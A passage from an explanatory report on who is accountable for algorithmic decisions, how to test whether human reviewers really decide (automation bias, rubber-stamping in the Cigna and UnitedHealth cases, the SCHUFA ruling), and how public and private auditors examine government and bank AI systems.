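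SR 26-2 does not cover generative AI, such as language models, or agentic AI, and leaves banks to choose suitable controls for both. It covers a statistical model that scores loan applicants, but not a language model that reads an application and recommends a refusal. The guidance also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules without a statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A bank that divided annual income by 26, as Robodebt did, could probably treat the calculation as outside the guidance.

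The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners, aimed mainly at generative and agentic AI. Following a recent executive order, the OCC (2026) uses "Super Intelligence" for what the law has so far called artificial intelligence. The framework suggests classifying systems by the possible consequences of failure instead of their technical sophistication, so a simple program that can start payments may rank as riskier than an advanced one that drafts internal texts. That approach would suit Robodebt much better than SR 26-2 does. A bank "may" identify accountable executives and an owner for each use, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The law firm stresses that the framework creates no enforceable requirements.

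State agencies supervise about 79 per cent of US banks. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that their umbrella group has published its own questions, document lists and risk tiers, which examiners may use. For generative AI, US examiners therefore have questions to ask about who is accountable, but neither SR 26-2 nor the OCC's framework requires a bank to have named anyone.

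Bank guidance has another limit for people like Pereira. SR 26-2 defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, and it focuses on the bank's safety. Wrongly refusing a creditworthy applicant costs the bank a little interest, so a bank could manage its model risk well and still treat her badly. The roles in the guidance are worth copying, but someone must also be accountable for how decisions affect applicants.

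### A responsibility table for one loan model

The table below does this for the first bank Pereira applied to, which awards points for four factors and approves anyone who reaches 90. The first five rows broadly follow the roles in the 2011 guidance, with separate owners for data and software, and the last three add duties towards applicants and a final check. In practice, each row would also include a person's name and the date they took over.

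| Step | Who answers | What they can change | What the auditor checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the model | Head of consumer lending, as model owner | Which loans the bank scores, and whether it uses the model at all | Signed statement of purpose, and any loans scored outside it |
| Input data | Data manager | Sources and definitions | Whether inputs in 20 files match the applicants' documents |
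| Factors and points | Lead developer | The scoring rules | Reasons for each factor, and alternatives the developer rejected |
| Validation | Head of model validation | Can restrict or suspend the model | Reporting line, bonus terms, and an objection that led to a change |
| Software | Release manager | Can release or withdraw a version | Whether scores worked out by hand match the software's |
| Pass mark of 90 | Chief credit officer | The pass mark | Dated decision with the expected number of refusals |
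| Refusals and complaints | Head of customer decisions | Can reopen a case and reverse a refusal | Whether stated reasons match the points, and what followed five justified complaints |
| The whole arrangement | Head of internal audit | Can take findings straight to the board | Whether audit staff also validated the model |

If the bank buys the model from a vendor, the lead developer works for another company, but the row must still name someone at the bank. That person must be able to get test results and design documents from the vendor, so the auditor should also read the contract.

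Even when every row of the table has a job title, the auditor still has to check whether each person knew about the duty, had the power to change the step on the date in question, and received the information needed to use that power. The quickest way to find out is to follow a real error through the table.

Suppose Pereira complains that she got 8 points for her time in the job when the bank's rules give 12. The lead developer's document lists 12, and the validators tested a version that awarded 12. The release history shows that a programmer typed 8 during an update in March. The release manager approved the update without comparing any scores and did not tell the head of consumer lending, so she did not know there was a changed model to report for validation. The release manager is responsible for the wrong number, and the head of consumer lending is responsible for having no procedure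 that would have alerted her to the update.

The correction raises Pereira's score from 72 to 76, so her refusal stands. But applicants since March who had been in their jobs as long as she had and scored between 86 and 89 should have passed, and the head of customer decisions has to find them and reopen their cases.

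## When human approval counts as a decision

Pereira's caseworker signed the refusal, so officially a person decided the claim. But if she would have refused any claim the software flagged, her signature made no difference. This is called rubber-stamping, which means approving a decision without the time, information or authority to decide otherwise. An auditor who finds it should treat the step as automated and look for those responsible among the people who bought the software, set its threshold and gave the caseworker only ten minutes to decide.

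### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs enough time to do the check the rules require. The caseworker should have averaged twelve months of income, which might take eight of her ten minutes and leave two for the rest of the file. A reviewer also needs more information than the system's output. The caseworker's screen showed a red flag but not the June figure that caused it, so she couldn't check whether the flag was right. A competent reviewer knows both the income rule and what the score measures. A caseworker who reads a score of 82 as an 82 per cent chance of fraud doesn't know what the score measures.

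A reviewer must have the authority in practice to reject the software's suggestion. Suppose a caseworker can refuse a claim alone but needs a supervisor's signature to restore a payment. She formally has a choice, but agreeing with the flag is always less work. Penalties for disagreeing with the software are seldom formal. If her manager's monthly report lists payments restored by mistake but not wrongful refusals, she will soon learn to avoid restoring payments when in doubt.

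Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, a reviewer must consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision. The AI Act's postponed rules for high-risk systems will require organisations to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They don't mention quotas or specify how much time a reviewer must have.

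### The SCHUFA ruling

Human approval may not change how EU law classifies a decision. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only calculated scores and that banks made the decisions. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the EU's Court of Justice rejected this argument. It held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

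The court gave two main reasons. First, according to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Second, there would be a gap in protection if the bank alone were treated as making the decision, because the applicant would have to ask the bank for an explanation that only SCHUFA could give. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the first reason rests on a factual finding. In the next dispute, someone will have to establish how the lender actually uses its scores, which is a job for an auditor as much as for a judge.

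The law firm Bristows notes in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* that the rule now reaches companies that only supply scores. It adds that the rule is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person affected never invokes it. Exceptions include cases where the automated decision is necessary for a contract or where a national law permits it with safeguards. The National Law Review reports that the Court of Justice left the German court to decide whether German law contained a valid exception.

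Two weeks after the ruling, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied it to a public body. The country's employment service had planned to sort jobseekers into groups with an algorithm that estimated their chances of finding work. A lower court had allowed this because counsellors would make the final decision. The Supreme Administrative Court set that judgment aside because the test was how far the computed result would determine what the counsellors did. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling of 2025 then spelled out what people can demand to know about such a score. Britain no longer follows the EU court, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 sets a similar test, based on whether there was "meaningful human involvement" in a decision.

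None of these sources sets a percentage at which a lender starts to draw strongly on a score. A high rate of agreement between scores and decisions is evidence that a lender does so, but a bank that checks each applicant properly could also refuse nearly everyone with a poor score.

### Cigna's bulk denials

US health insurers are defending lawsuits over whether their doctors really reviewed the claims they signed off on denying. In March 2023, ProPublica published an investigation of Cigna's PxDx system, which compares the procedure on a claim with the patient's diagnosis and flags combinations that Cigna's policies do not cover. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters, "We literally click and submit." According to the summary in Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, doctors used the system to deny more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending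 an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which gives both sides' positions, the company says that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate and that its medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approved a denial. The patients suing Cigna call this process rubber-stamping.

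Cigna argued that it kept its promise of a decision by a medical director because a medical director approved each denial. A federal judge in California, ruling on part of the dispute, rejected this reading in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). A plan that promises a doctor's decision does not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The judge added that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly cannot even oversee the algorithm.

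At this stage of a US lawsuit, however, the court assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true. It has decided that merely pushing a button would break the promise, but it hasn't decided whether Cigna's doctors did that. Its one factual finding was in Cigna's favour. Three of the six plaintiffs couldn't sue over the use of PxDx because their claims had never been through it. The system sends a separate letter with each denial, and those three had received none.

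By August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained, and Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), the parties proposed that the plaintiffs apply by 29 October to represent everyone affected. An earlier order had set the trial for 30 November 2027.

### The nH Predict lawsuit

The lawsuit against UnitedHealth concerns older patients who need nursing care after leaving hospital. The company's subsidiary naviHealth uses the tool nH Predict, which compares a patient with about six million others and estimates how many days of care they will need. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle in 2022 at 91. Wendell Potter, a former Cigna executive and now a critic of the industry, recounts in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* (2026) that UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and that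 Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

The plaintiffs allege that the tool took over decisions that the insurer had promised, in its own documents, to leave to physicians and clinical staff. UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. A judge dismissed several claims under state law but let those for breach of contract proceed. The Minnesota federal court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued in March, left open what role the tool plays but required UnitedHealth to hand over much of the evidence on that question. This includes documents on whether the company designed the tool to replace doctors' judgement, how its AI Review Board oversaw the tool, and how the company evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who recommended care.

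The staff records could matter most. Potter cites internal documents in which naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1 per cent of the predicted days, with possible discipline for staff who missed it. If that is right, even a well-qualified employee with ample time for each file could have had a strong reason to agree with the software. The court did not order UnitedHealth to disclose the source code, but the plaintiffs may not need it to show whether staff or the software made the decisions.

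The case will not end soon. In May, the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for the plaintiffs to seek class status, with the case ready for trial around 6 December 2027. The judge has since extended one deadline and asked the parties to propose new dates for others, according to a *Minute Entry* (2026) from September.

### Laws that require a clinician to decide

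California law allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, to deny care as medically unnecessary. Since January 2025 the state has expressly barred insurers from leaving that decision to AI. Federal rules for Medicare Advantage, the private plans for older Americans at issue in the UnitedHealth case, also require a physician or other suitable professional to review these denials before the insurer issues them.

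These rules specify who must decide but barely define what deciding involves, which is why Cigna could argue that a doctor's approval was enough. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each denial individually and exercise independent medical judgement, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. An insurer could still document compliance without doing a real review, but an auditor has more definite requirements to test.

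### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

Reviewers who have time, knowledge and authority may still defer to a computer, a tendency known as automation bias. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 US clinicians to identify the cause of acute breathing failure in written patient cases. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. Predictions from a normal model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, but those from deliberately biased models, including one that diagnosed pneumonia in everyone aged 80 or over, lowered it by 11.3 points. Some clinicians also saw which part of the X-ray had supposedly led to the biased prediction. Although the highlighted areas were often irrelevant, accuracy was still 9.1 points lower than without AI.

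Training does not solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. One group got sound advice throughout, while the other got advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The group given errors scored 73 per cent and the other group 85 per cent, an adjusted difference of 14 points (95 per cent interval 7 to 21). Some of that gap may reflect the loss of good advice rather than the harm of bad advice, and the trial cannot separate the two because it had no group that worked without AI. Jabbour and colleagues did have such a baseline, so the 11.3-point drop they found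 is better evidence that doctors do worse with wrong advice than with none.

Both experiments used written cases, and a doctor with a real patient may be more careful. At 16 primary care clinics in Kenya, clinicians in real consultations could press a button to get GPT-4o's comments on their notes, and were free to ignore them. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had physicians review 1,469 of these consultations from July to September 2024. The reviewers found potentially harmful recommendations in 115. Clinicians appeared to have adopted this advice fully in 25 cases and partly in 42, so it reached the final record in 67, or 58 per cent. By the researchers' count, clinicians followed only 22 per cent of the beneficial advice. Follow-up reviews found that no patient had come to harm from the potentially harmful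 advice.

These percentages do not show that clinicians prefer bad advice, because they do not measure the same thing. When the researchers reviewed the 37 most serious cases, they found that many were judgement calls and that most involved omissions, such as the AI endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician who then kept the original plan was counted as having adopted harmful advice, whereas following beneficial advice usually meant changing something. The 58 per cent is therefore weak evidence that the AI led clinicians to make mistakes, and better evidence that a qualified person with full authority to disagree often lets a bad recommendation stand.

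Well-written text may make this worse. Junior doctors at NYU Langone Health in New York edited AI-written summaries of hospital stays less than physician-written ones, although senior doctors found more errors in the AI summaries, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. The pilot covered only 100 admissions.

Current models make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o did, which helps patients but makes the remaining mistakes harder for reviewers to catch. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues (2005), people searching images for a target missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one in a hundred did. A doctor who has approved 99 good recommendations in a row is in much the same position when a bad one appears.

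### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green drew a radical conclusion from evidence of this kind in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies that require or encourage human oversight of government algorithms and argued that they have two flaws:

1. People mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. They follow wrong advice, override good advice and are poor at telling the two apart.
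2. The policies therefore legitimise flawed systems. An agency can adopt an algorithm that nobody would trust by itself, on the ground that a human has the final say, and that human then takes the blame when it fails.

Green would keep humans in the process, but he wants the agency to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and to provide evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan before the agency could go ahead.

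Some evidence indicates that people do better than Green suggests. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had produced wrong risk scores for some families. Call workers followed the recommendation less often when the score was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They also had the caller's account and the family's records, which gave them a basis for disagreeing. This suggests that oversight can work when reviewers have independent information, though it does not show how often the workers were right.

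Another reply is that human reviewers do more than catch errors. They can hear explanations that a fixed threshold doesn't take into account. Pereira, for example, could explain her holiday allowance to a caseworker, who might listen. Green could accept this and still question whether any caseworker had ten minutes to hear her. His own remedy could also fail, because an agency could write an impressive justification that nobody tests.

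Green's objection is hard to answer when a law merely requires a human to sign, but it is much weaker when the agency must show, with results, that its reviewers notice wrong outputs.

### A coin toss and a seatbelt

Dutch probation officers who used OxRec, the reoffending tool with the swapped formulas, were told that their unaided judgement was no better than a coin toss. An officer who believes that has little reason to overrule the tool's percentage. But the tool had done only moderately better than chance in its Dutch test.

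The message also confuses two abilities. A person may be worse than a formula at predicting reoffending in general but better at noticing when the formula doesn't fit. In the psychologist Paul Meehl's classic example from 1954, a formula may predict very well who goes to the cinema each week, but anyone who knows that a man has just broken his leg should ignore its prediction for him. Probation officers had this kind of knowledge, since some of their clients suffered from psychosis and the software had no field for it.

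In the Australian state of New South Wales, cameras photograph drivers and software checks the images for people without a seatbelt. At least three people review each potential offence before the state issues a fine, according to IDM's *NSW Agencies Cannot Say What AI They Run*, which reports on a 2026 study by the state's Audit Office. The software discards most images without any human seeing them, so the reviewers can't catch offences it misses.

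This review is promising more because of the photograph than because of the number of reviewers. Reviewers can see whether the driver is wearing a seat belt, and they need no special training to disagree with the software. A probation officer has no comparable way to check a prediction that someone will reoffend within two years.

Extra reviewers help only if they judge independently. Suppose three reviewers must approve each fine, and each would approve one in ten wrong flags. If they don't influence each other, one wrong flag in a thousand leads to a fine (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If the second and third reviewers see that a colleague has approved the image and agree without checking it, the rate stays at one in ten. An auditor should check what each reviewer sees, and how often the third rejects an image that the first two approved.

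### How an auditor can test approval

Suppose the software in Pereira's city flags 400 claims in a month. Caseworkers override 16 of the flags, or 4 per cent, by restoring the payment, and refuse the other 384 claims. The head of benefits tells the auditor that this low figure proves the software is accurate. A tenants' group tells the auditor that it proves rubber-stamping. In fact it proves neither, because the override rate mixes three quantities:

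override rate = w × c + (1 − w) × f

Here w is the share of flags that are wrong, c is the share of wrong flags that caseworkers override, and f is the share of correct flags that they override. Very different offices can arrive at the same 4 per cent:

| Office | Wrong flags (w) | Wrong flags overridden (c) | Correct flags overridden (f) | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate software, careful staff | 4% | 100% | 0% | 4% |
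| Poor software, staff who rarely check | 75% | 5.3% | 0% | 4% |
| Poor software, staff who override at random | 75% | 4% | 4% | 4% |

A high override rate would be just as ambiguous, since staff may be rejecting good advice. If the city made the rate a target, caseworkers could meet it by overriding flags at random. The auditor needs to determine w, c and f separately.

**Time per case.** The auditor first does the caseworkers' job and finds that averaging twelve months of income takes at least eight minutes. According to the log, caseworkers closed 340 of the 400 files faster than that and opened the payroll page in only 52. Short times can prove that a check did not happen, but long times can't prove that it did, because a file may stay open over lunch. A mandatory tick box, which the medical note-takers in Ontario lacked, wouldn't have proved it either, because a person can tick a box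 without reading the notes.

Flags with scores near the threshold of 70 should be more doubtful than those with high scores, so careful staff would normally override more of them. The auditor groups the 400 claims by score, draws 40 at random from each group and works out the correct decision for each claim from scratch.

| Score | Flagged claims | Overridden by caseworkers | Wrong flags among the 40 rechecked |
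|---|---|---|---|
| 70–79 | 200 | 8 (4%) | 34 (85%) |
| 80–89 | 130 | 5 (4%) | 29 (73%) |
| 90–100 | 70 | 3 (4%) | 20 (50%) |

The flags are much less reliable at the bottom of the range, but the caseworkers override them at the same rate throughout. If the sample is representative, about 300 of the 400 claims were wrongly flagged. Even if all 16 overrides were justified, the city refused about 284 people who had stated their income correctly.

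**Seeded cases.** The auditor can also plant invented claims whose correct outcome is known. Airports test baggage screeners this way, using software that sometimes inserts an image of a weapon into an X-ray. In the city, the auditor adds 40 wrongly flagged claims and 40 correctly flagged ones over several months. Caseworkers override 2 of the 40 wrong flags and 1 of the 40 correct ones. With so few cases, the true share of wrong flags they catch could be as high as 17 per cent, but even then they would approve about five in six.

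The invented claims have to look real and be rare, because staff who expect tests often will read more carefully than usual. It is fair to tell staff that tests take place, but not when. Nobody loses a payment, because the claimants don't exist.

Seeding can also show which condition is missing. The auditor could give one group of caseworkers twenty minutes per file and show another group the monthly income figures next to the flag. If only the second group starts catching wrong flags, the city should change the screen before it hires more staff. The auditor could also hide the score in some cases. If caseworkers refuse far fewer claims without it, they are drawing strongly on the score, a question the SCHUFA ruling left to be decided on the facts of each case.

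Reversals on appeal are easy to count, but they don't establish the error rate for all decisions. The complaint against UnitedHealth alleges that about 90 per cent of the denials that patients appealed were overturned, but that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would be 200 appeals and 180 reversals. If every reversal was an error, the error rate for all denials could be anywhere between 0.18 per cent and almost 100 per cent. The "90 per cent error rate" in many headlines describes only the patients who appealed, who probably had stronger cases than the rest.

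A reversal may not show that the original reviewer was careless, because patients often submit new documents with an appeal. The auditor can deal with both problems by deciding a random sample of unappealed refusals again on the evidence available at the time.

These tests all examine how people use a tool, which audits of the model leave out. In *Bias in the Loop*, Ugale (2026) urges US agencies to build such checks into their audits of fraud detection, because examiners under pressure predictably rely too much on risk scores. The tests also take little time. Rechecking the 120 sampled files at half an hour each would take the auditor 60 hours. Caseworkers spend more than that, about 64 hours, on the 384 refusals in a single month, at ten minutes each.

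## Who audits, with what powers, and what follows

An auditor can recheck those 120 files in 60 hours only if the city hands them over. The head of benefits could refuse, or she could cooperate fully and then not publish the report. Whether she can do either depends largely on who the auditor is and what the law entitles them to see.

### Independence

An auditor is independent to the extent that the audited organisation does not choose, pay, instruct or silence them. Suppose the head of benefits in Pereira's city hires an accountancy firm. She picks it from three bidders and pays it from her own budget, so the firm has a reason to please her if it wants next year's contract. She instructs it to examine only the model, so it does not check the payroll register. The contract also lets her decide whether to publish the findings. Some New York employers used this power to withhold bias audits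 they had paid for.

The city council could remove most of these problems without changing the firm. It could select the auditors itself, pay them from its own budget, let them decide what to examine, and commit in advance to publishing the report.

Auditors' financial independence is harder to protect in a young market. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* (Tech Policy Press) points out that many assessors are small organisations that can easily come to depend financially on the AI companies they assess. The leading US AI companies plan to hire their own outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The accord behind this plan names no auditors and is not legally binding, according to *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (Human Resources Director,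 2026).

The table compares the usual position of five kinds of auditor.

| Auditor | Who chooses and pays | Access | Skill | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit department | The organisation | Usually full | Knows the organisation well, AI less so | Little, beyond a direct line to the board |
| Hired firm | Usually the organisation | What the contract allows | Varies, with no agreed qualification | None |
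| Regulator | The state | Legal right to information within its field | Varies, often with few specialists | Can often order changes or impose fines |
| Supreme audit institution | The state, with legal protection from the government | Legal right to government files, less certain for vendors' | Strong on administration, often weaker on models | Can demand information but seldom changes |
| Journalists and researchers | Their employers or funders | Outputs, public documents and leaks | Sometimes excellent | None, apart from publicity |

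Independence and power don't always go together. A bank's validators work for the bank but may be able to suspend a model, whereas a court of audit that no minister can dismiss may have to rely on persuasion. The Dutch government appoints the members of the Netherlands Court of Audit for life, from a list drawn up by the lower house of parliament. *Artificial Intelligence and Public Sector Auditing* (Genaro-Moya, López-Hernández and Godz, 2025) notes that public auditors in some countries, including France and Spain, can also act as courts and recover misused public money. The recovered money goes back to the treasury, so this power would not help Pereira.

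Public auditors provide the best evidence of what audits of government AI achieve, because they publish unfavourable results and name the agencies concerned.

### Nine Dutch algorithms

Ministries and agencies supplied dozens of algorithms on request for the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Understanding algorithms* (2021). The Court found no suitable audit tool, so it developed its own framework with outside experts. The framework covers five subjects: governance and accountability, the model and its data, privacy, general IT controls (such as access rights and backups), and ethics. According to *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms*, the Court drew on existing rules such as the General Data Protection Regulation and published the framework's questions as a spreadsheet that auditors can filter by principle, such as fairness.

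The framework links each question to a risk, such as unauthorised staff altering the data. The auditor asks how the agency prevents this, examines the evidence and judges how much risk remains.

In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit applied the framework to nine algorithms then in use, chosen mainly for their risk and their impact on citizens and businesses. Three of the nine met all the basic requirements (*An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government*, 2022).

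| Purpose of the algorithm | Basic requirements | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing medical fitness to drive | Met | |
| Matching traffic fines to number plates | Met | |
| Checking benefit payments | Met | |
| Predicting where crime will occur | Not met | Police did not check for bias |
| Checking whether a foreign national is already registered | Not met | Outsourced without agreement on who was responsible for what |
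| Checking passport photographs | Not met | Same problem, and the agency could not verify the results itself |
| Assessing claims for Covid-19 business support | Not met | Weak IT controls |
| Awarding housing benefit | Not met | Weak IT controls |
| Assessing state pension claims | Not met | Weak IT controls |

"Not met" covers very different faults. The housing benefit algorithm failed because of its IT controls, and the Court did not report that the algorithm had wrongly refused anyone. The passport agency's problem is more worrying for the people affected, because its tool could discriminate by rejecting some people's photographs more often than others', and the agency would not be able to tell.

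The state secretary for digitisation promised immediate action. But the Netherlands Court of Audit called the reactions of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying", because they seemed to conflict with her intentions. The court could only urge the responsible minister to make both organisations address the risks.

### Systems that nobody has listed

An auditor has to know that a system exists before choosing to audit it. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations about their AI and counted 433 systems, 5 per cent of which were in the public Algorithm Register. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems, and for 35 per cent of the systems in use, they didn't know whether the system was performing as expected.

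The 5 per cent figure overstates the problem, because about two thirds of the systems mainly served internal processes, such as turning speech into text, and 167 were still experiments. But the organisations reported the systems themselves, so the 433 don't include any that management had forgotten or never known about.

The Court examines three algorithms a year in its annual audit, according to the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). About 125 systems remain after excluding the experiments and the 141 systems that organisations had already abandoned. The Court would need about 40 years to examine them all at that rate.

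The Netherlands Court of Audit recently examined iTrechter, which the police use to search data from number-plate cameras for suspicious patterns. In *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV*, published in May 2026, the auditors checked 48 risks and found that the police controlled most of them well or partly. For example, a public prosecutor has to approve each search profile, and no profile may run for more than a year. But the police had not carried out a legally required privacy assessment. The motorway team that the auditors studied also did not record what happened after a hit. As a result, nobody could establish how many hits officers had followed up or how many of those had led to anything, and any error rate would leave out drivers who were stopped without cause.

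### Audits of governance in Australia and Europe

In February 2025 the Australian National Audit Office published an audit of how the country's tax office governs its AI. The tax office had 43 models of its own in use and had not completed the required data ethics assessment for 74 per cent of them. The auditors found no evidence of ongoing performance monitoring for the 14 models introduced between July 2023 and May 2024. They rated the arrangements "partly effective" and made seven recommendations, all of which the tax office accepted.

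Four of the tax office's models help staff assess claims for work expenses. The office checked them for two possible biases, against men and against people who prepare their own returns, and found neither, according to iTnews' *ATO's AI models draw deep scrutiny*. The auditors noted these checks but found too little evidence that the office had considered whether the data were fit for purpose. The auditors did not test the models. Auditor-General Caralee McLiesh wrote that her office would focus on governance while it developed the ability to do more technical audits.

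The Audit Office of New South Wales' *Internal controls and governance 2026* (2026) covers ten state agencies with heavy or promising use of AI. All ten kept a register of AI systems, but four registers listed only systems that the agency had assessed under the state's AI framework, so those agencies cannot use them to find systems the assessments missed. All ten had considered who was accountable for AI, but only five had adapted their risk management to it and one had considered AI in its purchasing rules.

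The same report gives reason for caution about self-assessment. In their cyber security work, the auditors found that four agencies could not produce full evidence for the ratings they had given themselves. Across all subjects, repeat findings rose from 33 to 42 per cent of the total in a year, so agencies evidently do not always act on criticism the first time.

EUROSAI's *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026) is broader still. Twelve members of EUROSAI, the European organisation of supreme audit institutions, used more than 92 common questions on nine topics, including national strategies, budgets, infrastructure and staff. Fewer than half the countries reported a clearly defined AI budget. All had a body responsible for oversight, but only about half had published guidelines. The auditors concluded that governments were introducing AI faster than they could prove its effects. These findings can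 help a parliament decide where to spend money, but they are about countries' readiness, and a country could score well on every topic even if Pereira's city misread her income.

### What an audit of governance says about one decision

The Australian audit shows that the tax office might well not have noticed if a model had started to flag the wrong people. It does not show that this happened, or whether the office was right to question a particular taxpayer's expenses. A favourable audit would not have settled the individual case either. Good governance makes errors less likely, but it is hard to say by how much, because these auditors did not compare the accuracy of decisions at well-governed and badly governed agencies.

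The Dutch audits come closer to examining decisions because each covers a named system, but their grades describe remaining risk. The inspectors who recalculated the OxRec formula went further and found faults that questions about responsibilities or backups would probably have missed.

A governance auditor could narrow the gap at little extra cost by drawing 20 decisions at random and tracing each from the input data to the decision letter. The auditor is already on site and has a right to see the files. If a fault affects one decision in five, the chance of it appearing in at least one of the 20 is 1 − 0.8^20, or 99 per cent. If it affects one in twenty, the chance falls to 64 per cent. The auditor would no longer depend entirely on the agency's description of its own work, although 20 files are too few to give a precise error rate.

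### Trade secrets and contracts

Companies have real reasons to restrict access. A competitor could copy a model's design, an attacker could use the code to find weaknesses, and training data may contain other customers' personal details. Agencies add that claimants who know exactly what triggers a fraud check can avoid it, and that police methods lose their value once criminals understand them.

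Most of these reasons apply to publication and are much weaker when only an auditor bound by confidentiality sees the material. A company can fairly reply that every additional reader increases the risk of a leak, and that an audit firm may also work for the company's competitors.

Several compromises address this, besides the secure rooms and remote interfaces that Casper and colleagues proposed. The think tank interface wants the EU's AI Office to accredit assessors of general-purpose models and protect the commercially sensitive details they receive. The EU's AI Act grants access in stages. Authorities can obtain a high-risk system's documentation and data, but they get its source code only on a reasoned request, when they need it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. This order seems sensible, provided that a company cannot delay each stage for months.

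A public body may be unable to give auditors access to an algorithm because it lacks that access itself. The Dutch passport agency had outsourced its algorithm and could not check the results independently, so even an auditor with full legal access to the agency's files would have found little in them. This problem is probably common, since all twelve countries in the EUROSAI audit relied on outside providers for their infrastructure.

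The best time to solve it is before signing the contract, when the vendor still wants the sale. The Netherlands Court of Audit suggests drawing on the requirements in its framework when drafting such contracts. Pereira's city could have asked for the version history, test results, copies of old models and the right to run test cases, both for itself and for its public auditor. A small city may lack the bargaining power to get all this from a large vendor, which is a reason for cities to buy jointly or for the law to impose the terms.

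### Scarce expertise and missing rules

Every country in the EUROSAI audit reported a shortage of AI experts. Genaro-Moya and her co-authors report that less than 1 per cent of AI graduates in the United States choose a job in government. They add that public auditors have little experience with AI and few manuals to work from, though five European audit institutions published a guide to auditing machine learning in 2020. An audit office can hire outside specialists for a difficult model, but it then has to check whether they also work for the vendor.

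The private market has the same shortage and fewer rules. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* from DSIT, the British technology ministry, lists quality, skills, access to information and innovation as the market's main challenges. A practising auditor argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that rules would also protect careful auditors from competitors who undercut them by doing less. A buyer who only needs a certificate has little reason to pay for 60 hours of file checks when another firm will issue one based on a questionnaire.

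Financial auditing took decades to develop its rules. fathomai's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* recounts that investors had no standard way to verify a company's accounts before the US securities laws of 1933 and 1934. Shared accounting standards, licences and codes of conduct followed, and the collapses of Enron and WorldCom led to stricter oversight of auditors. An accountant who negligently approves false accounts may now lose their licence or have to pay damages. AI auditors have no comparable licence, and it is often unclear whether someone like Pereira could sue an audit firm that had wrongly approved the city's software.

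Auditors can follow strict rules of conduct before the profession settles on its methods. They can already declare conflicts of interest, keep the evidence, state what they did not examine and accept liability for false statements. The objection that strict standards would be premature applies to methods. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it notoriously difficult to design evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know, so a profession that settled on its methods now might choose bad ones. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) already offers some working materials: a matrix for assigning responsibilities, interview questions for each group involved and a report template.

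### From a failed audit to a quiet withdrawal

The Criminality Anticipation System (CAS), the police system that failed the Dutch audit in 2022, shows how long consequences can take. It estimated where certain crimes were likely, mainly from earlier crime reports. The police used it for about ten years, according to the minister's answers to parliamentary questions in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid El Abassi (DENK)* (2026).

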